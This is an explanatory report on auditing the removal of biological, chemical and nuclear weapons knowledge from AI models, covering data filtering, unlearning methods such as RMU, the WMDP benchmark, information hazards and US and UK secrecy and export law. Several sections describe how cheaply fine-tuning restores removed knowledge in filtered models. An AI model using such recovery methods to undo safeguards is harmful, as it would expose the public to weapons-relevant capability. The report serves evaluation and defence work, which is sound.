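# Handling Hazardous Information When Auditing the Removal of Weapons Knowledge from AI Models

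## Why a test for missing weapons knowledge is itself dangerous to run

AI models learn from very large collections of text or biological data, some of which bears on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Some developers try to build models that lack this knowledge, and this report calls any such attempt knowledge removal. In a removal audit, someone tests whether the knowledge is really gone and reports the result. The auditor needs dangerous questions, people allowed to read the answers, a safe place to run the model and a decision about what to publish. Each of these can spread the information that the developer wanted to keep out of circulation.

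Developers can remove knowledge from a model by filtering or unlearning. In filtering, they delete documents on the unwanted subject before training, so the model never learns from them. In unlearning, they adjust a trained model's weights, the numbers set by training, until it does badly on the forget set (the texts or questions that define what it should lose) and still does well on everything else. One common unlearning method scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it processes text from the forget set.

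Neither form of removal is the same as teaching a model to refuse, because a model that refuses may still hold the knowledge, and a user may find a way around the refusal. The auditor therefore looks for residual knowledge, which includes both what the model reveals when asked and what someone could easily restore. Restorable knowledge matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further (fine-tune) and no developer can recall. Besides questioning the model, the auditor has to try to restore the missing knowledge and report how much effort that took.

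Outsiders can't rely on developers' claims alone to know whether weapons knowledge has been removed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) notes that several leading developers mention filtering their training data, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the outcome.

### What happened when researchers tried to put the knowledge back

*Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025, is the best-known evidence that filtering can work. Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the University of Oxford trained a series of language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The strictest filter removed any document containing two or more blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The team then tested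 the models on WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge closely related to weapons work.

The unfiltered model scored 43.0% on multiple-choice questions, and the strictly filtered one scored 35.4%. In a harder format, where the model never sees the options side by side, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%. Guessing gives 25%. Average performance on general tests fell slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the filtered models on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The clear gap was that a filtered model could still answer using a relevant passage supplied in the prompt, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to work with them.

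A second project had much less encouraging results. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built a set of tests called BioRiskEval for models trained on biological sequences instead of prose. They mainly tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. BioRiskEval measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence.

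For the sequence test, the researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on a group of related viruses and held back one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on a single high-end chip, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. The model did worse when they held back a whole genus. Its prediction error fell by only about 20% after 1,000 steps in one experiment and showed no significant improvement after 2,000 in another.

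The mutation test compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Evo 2 scored 0.034 before fine-tuning and 0.164 after 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 chip-hours. Wei and colleagues also got 0.159 without retraining the model, by fitting a simple statistical readout to its internal activity. This was comparable to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

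This is good evidence that a filter can leave something behind, but some of the 0.159 came from the readout's own training examples. The same readout reached roughly 0.10 on an ordinary language model with no training on DNA sequences (calculated from the 52.8% advantage that Wei and colleagues report for Evo 2). *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, adds that Evo 2's predictions are too weak and unreliable to weaponize easily today.

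BioRiskEval also lacked an unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison possible by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model at five sizes. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 in computing time.

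*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reported that the filtered model resisted 10,000 steps of further training. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, estimated that anyone with a suitable dataset and the skill to use it could reverse that safeguard for less than $100, which puts the optimistic and pessimistic results close together on cost. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with a remark by Stephen Casper, one of the leaders of the original study, in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. He said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

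Other recent work mostly supports filtering over unlearning, though it doesn't suggest that filtering is permanent. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they deleted individual tokens, their largest model ended up about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. They also found filtering ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that, with enough tuning of the attack, none of several well-known unlearning methods stopped a model from relearning WMDP's biology material.

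In the newest result, from November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi combined the two approaches in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and also pushed the model away from medical text at intervals during training. To bring their largest model, with about a billion parameters, level with an unfiltered one, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

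That is a twentyfold gain. The token count is also less than 1% of the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used on their models. But the two studies use models of different sizes and define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stop when the model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues measure performance on exam questions. "Recovered" has no standard meaning yet, so an auditor who doesn't define it in advance could probably reach either verdict on the same model.

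### True information that does harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He catalogued these risks without trying to weigh them against the benefits of openness. Four of his categories closely fit a removal audit.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such detail, because a capable person who learns that something is possible can work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which are promising, so pointing out the promising ones saves them a long search. An enemy hazard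 is the risk that an opponent grows stronger by obtaining information. Bostrom's main illustration is military research that leaks, so that a country's enemies use its own inventions against it.

People who defend the release of sensitive work often say that everything in it was already public. Wei and colleagues defend BioRiskEval this way, arguing that all the data and code they used were previously available. This is a fair answer to worries about a data hazard, but it doesn't address the risk of drawing attention to dangerous information that is already public.

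### Four points of exposure

An audit creates or exposes dangerous information in the forget set and test questions, the model's answers, any method that recovers the knowledge, and the report.

Specialists build the forget set, the material a model should lose, by going through a literature and picking out the parts that matter. Every document they choose may already be public, but their selection is not, and it is most useful to a person with bad intentions and little training, who wouldn't know what to read. Test questions are shorter but can reveal more per line, since a good question shows which step an expert considers difficult. Attaching the answer key turns this attention hazard into a data hazard, because the test then supplies the dangerous information as well as pointing to it.

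Someone who has already downloaded the filtered model could also misuse a forget set, by retraining the model on it to restore the missing knowledge. The estimate that reversing *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, which Maiwald and colleagues note may not always be true. Keeping the forget set private therefore helps keep the knowledge removed. Only registered users can get WMDP's biology forget set. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the documents their filter caught.

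A transcript of the model's answers will be mostly mistakes if the removal worked, but it may contain usable instructions if the removal failed, and nobody can be sure which until someone qualified has read it. Grading the answers makes the transcript more dangerous, because a language model's raw output mixes sound advice with nonsense and a would-be attacker has trouble telling them apart. An expert's grades separate the two for anyone who sees the file later, such as a curious employee, a contractor or an intruder who has broken into the server.

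Some test formats don't require the model to write anything. In their harder format, O'Brien and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each of several prewritten answers. But the test file then has to contain the correct answers. Open-ended questions keep them out of the file, but the model may write them in the transcript. The choice of format therefore mostly determines whether the test file or the transcript needs to be secured.

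An auditor who only asks the model ordinary questions will miss knowledge that an afternoon of fine-tuning brings back. But an auditor who recovers that knowledge then has to protect both the recovery procedure, which anyone with the same open weights can repeat, and the restored model, which a thief could use directly.

OpenAI deliberately accepted this risk with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers pushed the model's biological abilities as high as they could and compared the result with the ordinary version on four evaluations from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. OpenAI was not testing a claim about filtering, but a serious removal audit has to do something similar, temporarily creating the model that the developer promised not to make.

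Publishing the methods used in such work creates what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, on a small scale. The review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describes another group that got past Evo 2's filter by fine-tuning the model on data from 110 human-infecting viruses, though the model gained only modest abilities. Published recoveries have so far involved fairly weak models. The same methods would carry over to stronger models but might require more resources, since Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery becomes more resource-intensive as model size increases.

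An audit report can help a reader with bad intentions even if it includes no questions, answers or methods. If it reports only that a certain downloadable model still holds what its developer tried to remove, that reader learns which model to pick. Results by topic would also show which topics to try, and a cost figure would show whether the attempt is affordable. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their central conclusion could be an information hazard. They published it because they thought others needed to know that filtering was not enough, but they withheld the model weights, the filtered and withheld data and the fine-tuning code. They also state that the paper contains all the information needed to reproduce the results, so withholding these materials mainly slows a skilled reader down.

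Saying nothing is also risky, because developers and governments may go on relying on a safeguard that has failed. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression tends to backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is worth having. A report with an obvious gap could have that effect.

### The nearer the test, the fewer the witnesses

None of the experiments above tested weapons knowledge itself. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, and this choice also lets almost anyone repeat the work. O'Brien and colleagues used proxy questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind but safe enough to share. Maiwald and colleagues came closer by working with real viral proteins, and they withheld most of their materials. But they write that they measured skill at predicting proteins, not the ability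 to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this type.

Throughout this subject, the closer a test comes to the real danger, the fewer people tend to be allowed to write it, run it, read the results or check them, though Wei and colleagues worked with human viruses and still released their code. Thousands of researchers can examine a proxy test and object that it measures the wrong thing. Only a few dozen may be able to read a test that measures the dangerous knowledge directly, and everyone else has to trust their judgment.

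Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. US law treats information about their design as Restricted Data, which is classified even if no official has marked it. Most scientists might therefore be legally barred from writing down a question precise enough to determine whether a model has such knowledge.

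## What the law lets an auditor see in nuclear, chemical and biological matters

Most of the nuclear restrictions come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and no comparable statute covers biology or chemistry. *Security Classification of Information*, an older history of US secrecy rules, describes that Act and its 1946 predecessor as the only US statutes that set up a program for restricting information. The government classifies its other secrets under Executive Order 13526, which covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. So a nuclear question that someone writes at a private company may already be secret by law, while a biology question written there almost certainly isn't.

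### Nuclear knowledge starts out secret

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the Department of Energy has declassified. Almost all the data on producing energy has been declassified, according to the department's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), so an auditor has to worry mainly about data on weapons and on the production of special nuclear material.

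Most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Restricted Data needs no such step, which is why lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". In *AI "Born Secret"?*, a legal analysis from Princeton University, Zhang and Henderson write that the doctrine applies equally to a government laboratory, a private research facility and an undergraduate who works out such information alone.

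The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), are less absolute than the nickname. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the head of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether to classify it. The official must consider how widely known the information is, whether it would help a terrorist or a hostile state, and how its release would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official can't classify the information.

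Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information from private work by someone in the United States who has no government contract, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision, but it needn't describe the information. There are few known cases. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, first reported that the government had used this power only once, on a uranium enrichment process called SILEX. It later corrected this after the department's classification director recalled at least one other case, involving a laser enrichment technology.

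It is unclear whether a private auditor's question becomes secret as soon as the auditor types it, as the presumption of secrecy suggests, or only when the Secretary signs something, as the signature requirement suggests. But the Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who generates material that might contain Restricted Data to protect it at the highest level it could merit until a trained classifier has reviewed it, and to have the Energy Department review it before publication. If no existing guide settles the matter, the file counts as at least Secret until the department decides, which can take 90 days. A company without a secure facility probably can't lawfully store the file during that time.

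An auditor can avoid this by keeping to subjects that the regulations presume to be open. These include basic physics, chemistry and engineering, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material. The regulations presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing the material are secret. But questions about open subjects are poor substitutes for questions about secret ones. A model could answer them well after losing every weapon secret, or badly because it had lost a lot of ordinary physics.

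To read Restricted Data, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know. The Energy Department's Q clearance covers Restricted Data at all three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Its lower clearance, L, covers only the Confidential level. Defense Department clearances also give access after a briefing. A Secret clearance from that department covers Secret Restricted Data, except for information that reveals how a weapon works or how its components are designed, which requires a higher clearance and another briefing.

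An L clearance also covers Formerly Restricted Data up to the Secret level. Despite its name, this information is still classified. It mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as their yields, numbers and locations, and the Energy and Defense Departments control it jointly. According to the Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), Congress created the category in 1954 because everyone who stored or maintained the weapons needed a Q clearance, and military staff changed posts too often for the slow clearance process. A removal audit has less use for this category because knowing where weapons are kept doesn't help anyone build one.

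In August 2026 the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) replaced the department's 2011 order on handling such data. Under the new order, a person has a need to know only when the information is necessary for a "lawful and authorized government function". A weapons scientist who moved to an AI company therefore couldn't use secret knowledge in a private audit, even with a valid clearance, unless the government had authorized the audit as its own work. The data may be kept only on networks restricted to people with the right clearance and need to know, which rules out an AI company's ordinary servers. Foreign nationals can see the data only under formal agreements between governments.

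The order also abolishes Sigma 18, one of several special categories that add restrictions to the clearances. Sigma 18 covered complete weapon designs and the computer codes for designing weapons, which are still classified. Sigma 20, which covers crude or improvised nuclear devices, remains in force and is probably the category closest to the terrorist scenarios that worry AI developers. A companion order approved the same day, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026), limits design-related work on improvised devices to sites the department has designated. Neither order mentions AI, and it isn't clear whether writing test questions about an improvised device counts as design-related work.

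Grading a model's answers is a separate problem, because people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature. Their reaction would show outsiders which version is right. The rule doesn't mention chatbots, but a cleared physicist who told a developer that its model had answered correctly would give away the same thing. Even a one-line verdict could reveal too much. The Department of Energy warns that, in assessments of foreign weapons programs, "a simple statement on the viability of the design would be enough" to turn an analysis into Restricted Data. This helps explain why testing models for nuclear knowledge tends to happen inside government. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes tests of Anthropic's model Claude by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA),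 the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

### Public facts that add up to a secret

An auditor who uses only published sources can still end up with classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, open facts can become classified by association, when two or more combine into a classified statement. They can also become classified by compilation, when a large number of similar items gain enough value through "selection, arrangement, or completeness" to merit protection as a whole. The Nuclear Weapons Handbook's *Classification* (2020), a US government reference work, warns that such combinations can be found on the internet.

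Compilation is the bigger worry for a removal audit, because a nuclear forget set is this kind of selection from public documents. The documents that a developer's filter catches could raise the same problem, even though the developer only wanted to discard them.

People who classify documents never mark a compilation paragraph by paragraph, although they may mark other secret documents that way. Each item may be harmless alone, so nobody can black out the dangerous lines and release what remains. An auditor could perhaps publish a few items as examples, but the Energy Department would need to set the limit.

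The best-known court case on these ideas began in 1979, when the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and put the story together from public material. In *'Born Classified'*, a law column from that March, Goodale (1979) explained how unusual the government's theory was. The government claimed it had to show only that the article's contents met the definition of Restricted Data and that the magazine would publish them with the knowledge the Act specifies, even if nobody had classified or leaked them.

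The trial judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* blocked publication of the article. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster (Warren, 1979). The government argued that the danger lay in the combination of facts, in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (quoted in Zhang and Henderson).

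No higher court decided whether Warren was right. Others published similar information, the government gave up, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on October 1, 1979, in a one-word entry (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine ran the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion still provides precedent for later classification decisions, while Zhang and Henderson note that it isn't binding, so a future judge wouldn't have to follow it.

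### Can a model's words be Restricted Data?

If a model gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb, Zhang and Henderson think the text may well be Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. They suggest that if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, the model itself, or at least the weights that hold the information, might also be born secret. If a developer keeps the weights private and can prevent the model from outputting the secrets, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. The Code of Federal Regulations fits this view fairly well, because its rules on classified material cover electronic files as well as paper and apply to whatever holds or discloses a secret.

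There are decent arguments on the other side. The Federation of American Scientists points out that disputes like the one over Morland's article concerned information that the government had already generated and classified. A model could rediscover an existing secret, as Morland did, but it might also produce an idea that no government scientist has had, and the 1979 case offers little guidance on such ideas.

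Much of what models write about weapons is also either widely known or wrong. Wide circulation counts against classifying a statement, and there seems to be little reason to protect a false statement about bomb design. But only an expert with government clearance to see the secrets can reliably separate the false statements from the true ones, and that expert may not be allowed to tell the developer the result.

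A developer's legal risk also depends on what it knew. The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson argue that Warren largely assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. By that logic, a developer's own public warnings about nuclear misuse could count against it.

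If a removal audit finds residual knowledge, the developer has written grounds for believing that its model contains weapon secrets. If the model is already on the internet, the finding comes too late to be of much use. Unauthorized disclosure doesn't automatically declassify Restricted Data, so on the broadest reading of the law everyone with a copy would be holding classified material. Prosecutors seem unlikely to pursue thousands of downloaders, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a developer not to run the audit.

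Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and give smaller developers a formal way to request an evaluation, because informal conversations with officials may work only for a handful of big laboratories. They also argue that the Act may override state laws on nuclear risks from AI. If they are right, a state that tried to require nuclear audits could lose in court.

### Biology is mostly open

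In biology, the US government generally can't classify research that it neither commissioned nor controls. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify even the government's own information only if they find that disclosure could damage national security, and it excludes basic scientific research with no clear connection to national security. Under NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify it where national security demands control.

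A private company's biology questions therefore stay outside the classification system unless the government commissions them or contributes secrets. The main exception is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government order inventors to keep a patent application secret even if they did all the work privately. This should rarely affect auditors, who have little reason to patent a test.

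A dispute over bird flu in 2011 and 2012 showed that governments have limited power over completed research. Two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had made H5N1 influenza viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended that the teams leave important details out of their papers, but it couldn't compel them to. A few months later it reversed its advice, and both papers came out. The Dutch government could do more than advise, and it required the Dutch team to get an export license before sending its manuscript abroad.

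Secrecy is nearly useless once a paper has been published. The 1997 review by the Department of Energy explains why by distinguishing three kinds of information, and the distinction applies well beyond nuclear physics. A government can keep a military plan secret because an opponent can't work it out from nature, but it can't keep a scientific fact secret, because any skilled investigator may discover it. Technical information, meaning how to use the facts to make something, falls in between, and the reviewers thought it might be worth protecting even after the underlying science had been published. In biology, too, most of the papers are public, and much of the difficulty lies in choosing among them and getting the methods to work.

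A biology auditor therefore has to rely mostly on private restrictions, such as confidentiality agreements, background checks and short lists of approved readers. A government partner may be able to label its own contribution controlled but unclassified, meaning that it isn't legally secret but only approved recipients may see it. The Nuclear Weapons Handbook explains that this label requires an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy that calls for protection. An agency can't apply it to a company's independent work just because the work looks alarming.

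It is still a federal crime to distribute information on making a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon of mass destruction while intending that it be used for a violent federal crime, or to give it to someone while knowing that they plan to use it that way. An honest auditor who checks the recipients should be in little danger of breaking this law.

### Chemistry is open, secret and in between

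Journals and old patents cover much of the basic science of toxic chemicals, but governments that once had chemical weapons programs, or that now prepare defenses against chemical weapons, hold classified information about how these weapons perform in practice. A private chemist can write questions about the published science. Testing a model for the classified information requires an expert with a security clearance, and an auditor without such an expert has no good way to judge how much the open questions miss.

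Export controls also restrict unclassified technical data. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover data for designing, producing or using military items, including chemical warfare agents. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology for goods with both civilian and military uses, such as certain precursor chemicals and production equipment, as well as technology related to some pathogens. Under both sets of rules, giving controlled data to a foreign citizen who isn't a US permanent resident counts as an export, even within the United States.

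These controls generally do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research that scientists are free to publish. It is less clear how they apply to a held-back set, the test questions an evaluator considers too sensitive to publish. Questions that only repeat the literature should fall outside the controls. But an expert who adds unpublished know-how to the answer key may create controlled data, and the auditor might then need a license to share it with a foreign colleague. A model's answers could raise the same problem if they contain unpublished controlled details.

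The Commerce Department's rules on sharing technology are the wrong way round for an audit of dangerous knowledge. They generally stop applying to technology once someone posts it openly, but sending unpublished technology in confidence to a few carefully chosen foreign experts may require a license.

### The British rules

Britain has no exact equivalent of the born-secret doctrine, but some of its laws are similar. The Atomic Energy Act 1946 restricts the disclosure of certain information about atomic energy plants, and the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 adds offenses covering nuclear security and uranium enrichment. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds officials and government contractors, but it can also apply to other people who receive their secrets. British export controls cover some unpublished technology, much as American controls do.

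The Terrorism Act 2000 may matter more to a private auditor. Under the Act, a person who collects information likely to be useful to a terrorist commits a crime unless they have a reasonable excuse. Academic research can count as an excuse, and a properly commissioned audit probably would too. Still, anyone compiling a forget set in Britain has good reason to write down its purpose first.

According to The Nuclear Weapons Handbook, the United States may share some Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data with Britain under a 1958 defense agreement, but only through approved channels. British officials don't get access to that data just because both countries want to test the same model.

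The table simplifies the US position. AI laws that require developers to publish safety documents generally allow redactions, so they don't force anyone to release the restricted material.

| Domain | Who may write the questions | Who may read the answers | What may be published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Anyone, on subjects presumed open. For weapon secrets, only cleared experts with a need to know, working in approved facilities | Only cleared people with a need to know, if the answers may contain Restricted Data | Open material. Anything that might contain Restricted Data needs Energy Department review first, including some collections of public facts |
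| Biological | Any qualified person, unless the questions draw on government secrets | Anyone the evaluator approves. Foreign citizens may need a license for controlled, unpublished details | Most privately written material, so the evaluator usually has to decide what is too dangerous |
| Chemical | Any qualified chemist, on open material. Cleared experts for military secrets | Anyone the evaluator approves, for open material. Foreign citizens may need a license for controlled data, and classified answers require a clearance | Open material. Unpublished military data may need government approval, and classified material stays secret |

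## How test questions are written without becoming instructions

Auditors who can legally write biology or chemistry questions still have to make them hard enough to detect weapons knowledge without teaching any. They usually ask proxy questions, which cover subjects close to the dangerous knowledge, and hope that a model that fails them also lacks the dangerous knowledge.

The best-known collection of proxy questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, from 2024. More than twenty universities, consultants and companies worked on it, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that convened them. The benchmark is old for this field, but developers kept using it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a document in which the AI company xAI lists WMDP among its tests.

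### From a threat to a question

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) began with threat models, which describe how an AI model could help someone build and use a weapon. The one for biology follows an attacker from the first idea through design, construction and testing to release. They tried to cover every stage, but left out some areas of biology because they didn't want to list them in public. For the release stage, they used questions about past attacks and included none on how someone might release a pandemic pathogen. The public test therefore has limited coverage of some areas where a mistake would matter most.

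WMDP sorts knowledge into three levels. It treats general biology, such as what mitochondria do, as harmless knowledge that models should keep. The most dangerous level is knowledge that would directly help someone make a weapon. WMDP's questions come from the level in between, which is expert knowledge that a weapon-maker would probably need but couldn't use as instructions.

Some of the questions cover precursors, which a person has to learn before the dangerous material makes sense. An early funding proposal for the project, on the grant website Manifund, gives the example of reverse genetics, a set of virology techniques that isn't hazardous in itself but is necessary for more hazardous work. Other questions cover neighbors, meaning information close to the hazardous material. In chemistry, questions on a single topic can range from harmless to alarming, so the writers worked near the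 boundary without crossing it. A third group covers components. A cyberweapon needs several working parts, and a model that has lost knowledge of one of them is less useful to an attacker. Some components have both good and bad uses, and the writers preferred those used mainly for attack so that unlearning would hurt defenders less.

Experts then wrote multiple-choice questions with four options, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. A computer can grade these questions in minutes, and any researcher can rerun the test. The questions cost more than $200,000 in total, or over $50 each. According to the Manifund proposal, consultants might drift into writing general biology and chemistry questions, which would produce a dataset of knowledge that models should keep. A proxy question can therefore fail because it is too dangerous or because it is so safe that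 it only measures general science knowledge.

The last step was to remove questions that had turned out too dangerous. If an expert flagged a question as sensitive, the team dropped it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped check the questions against US export controls on military and dual-use technical data. The first release had 4,157 questions. A revised version has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on computer security.

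The process was careful, but each expert flagged questions according to a personal view of the risks, so the line between public and private questions reflects individual judgments. Li and colleagues also concede that the benchmark "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", which is another instance of the attention hazard. Screening questions one at a time can reduce this hazard but probably can't remove it, because the choice of topics also reveals information.

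The forget set is more sensitive than the questions. For biology, it consists of the scientific papers that the experts used to write the questions, all from PubMed, a public index of medical literature. The team was much more open about computer security, and published the search terms it used to collect the forget set and the instructions it gave to the AI model that sorted the results. The registration requirement for the biology papers is a fairly weak barrier. It creates a record of who asked for them and may deter a casual troublemaker, but it can't stop an approved user from sharing the file.

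### The 122 questions that stayed private

After the screening, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. They used them to check whether the public questions were good stand-ins for more dangerous ones.

The WMDP Benchmark ran the check on two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which have about 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. It removed the knowledge with RMU, an unlearning method that was introduced in the same paper and does not use the test questions. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set toward a large random pattern and penalizes any change on ordinary text.

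The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP's public biology questions and on parts of MMLU, a broad exam researchers use to check that a model still works.

| Model | WMDP biology (public) | College biology | Virology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 63.7 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 31.2 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, before | 75.3 | 88.9 | 57.2 | 72.6 |
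| Yi-34B, after | 30.7 | 84.0 | 22.3 | 70.6 |

Li and colleagues kept some questions out of the public set because they were more dangerous. Both models still did well on these private questions before unlearning and badly afterwards. The team shows the private scores on a chart, describes them as similar to the public ones, and concludes that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge.

The result shows that unlearning affected more than the published questions. If RMU had only spoiled the model's answers to those questions, its scores on the held-back questions should have stayed high. The result also makes it less likely that the experts avoided hazardous details so thoroughly that their public questions measured something unrelated.

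But the correlation is based on only two models, each tested twice, and is mostly due to every score dropping. The same project wrote both sets of questions in the same format, probably from much the same literature, so their scores would be expected to rise and fall together. The held-back set also covers only the hazardous knowledge that experts on an unclassified academic project had and were willing to write down, so it can't be used to check whether the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge beyond that.

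The questions in the virology column are ordinary textbook questions, and both models fell to about the level of guessing on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much. They used Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text to protect, which gave the method little information about where dangerous virology ends and the rest of virology begins. A method that removes introductory virology will also remove the knowledge needed to answer 122 harder questions about dangerous biology. The public and private scores may therefore match largely because RMU is imprecise. A more precise method, which any developer would prefer, could lower the public score and leave more of the knowledge tested by the private questions in place.

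Some of the team's side experiments suggest that removal spreads unpredictably. They used RMU to remove harmless school subjects from Zephyr-7B, then tested related subjects that they wanted to keep. Removing law cut the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics cut the economics score to 27.3% but lowered the econometrics score only from 45.6% to 41.2%. The proxy method depends on removal spreading, since it assumes that removing nearby knowledge also removes the dangerous knowledge, but nobody knows in advance whether a given weapons topic will behave like jurisprudence or like econometrics.

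### What a small secret set costs

Secret test questions are expensive to write and dangerous to store, so sets of them tend to be small, and a small set can't detect a small amount of knowledge left in the model.

A model that guesses on four-option questions will get 25% right on average, but its score on any one test will vary by luck. On a test with n questions, about 95% of guessing models will score within 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / n) of 25%. That margin is 2.4 percentage points for the 1,273 questions in the public set and 7.7 points for the 122 in the held-back set. If a model scores 31% on the public set after unlearning, it is clearly above chance, because a guessing model would rarely score above 27.4%. The same score on the held-back set could be luck, because the margin there extends to 32.7%.

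This matters because both unlearned models scored about 31% on the public questions. The Center for AI Safety, writing about an earlier version of the method and the benchmark, called the result random chance, while Li and colleagues more cautiously call it near random. With 1,273 questions, luck is very unlikely to explain the six points above the 25% expected from guessing.

A model can score above chance on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject, because the wording or length of the options often hints at the answer. An above-chance score therefore doesn't show that a model still holds weapons knowledge. The strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, for example, beat chance on WMDP's biology questions only when the prompt listed the options together. If a similar model that never learned the subject exists, its score is a better baseline for an auditor than the 25%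 expected from guessing.

A larger secret set would reduce the margin of error, to six points at about 200 questions. To have a four-in-five chance of catching a model whose true score is 31%, an auditor would need roughly 425 questions, more than three times the 122 that WMDP held back. Results by topic would require even more. WMDP sorts its biology questions into six categories, and if the 122 were spread evenly among them, each category would have about 20 questions and a margin of 19 points, so an auditor could miss a model that had kept a good deal of knowledge in one category.

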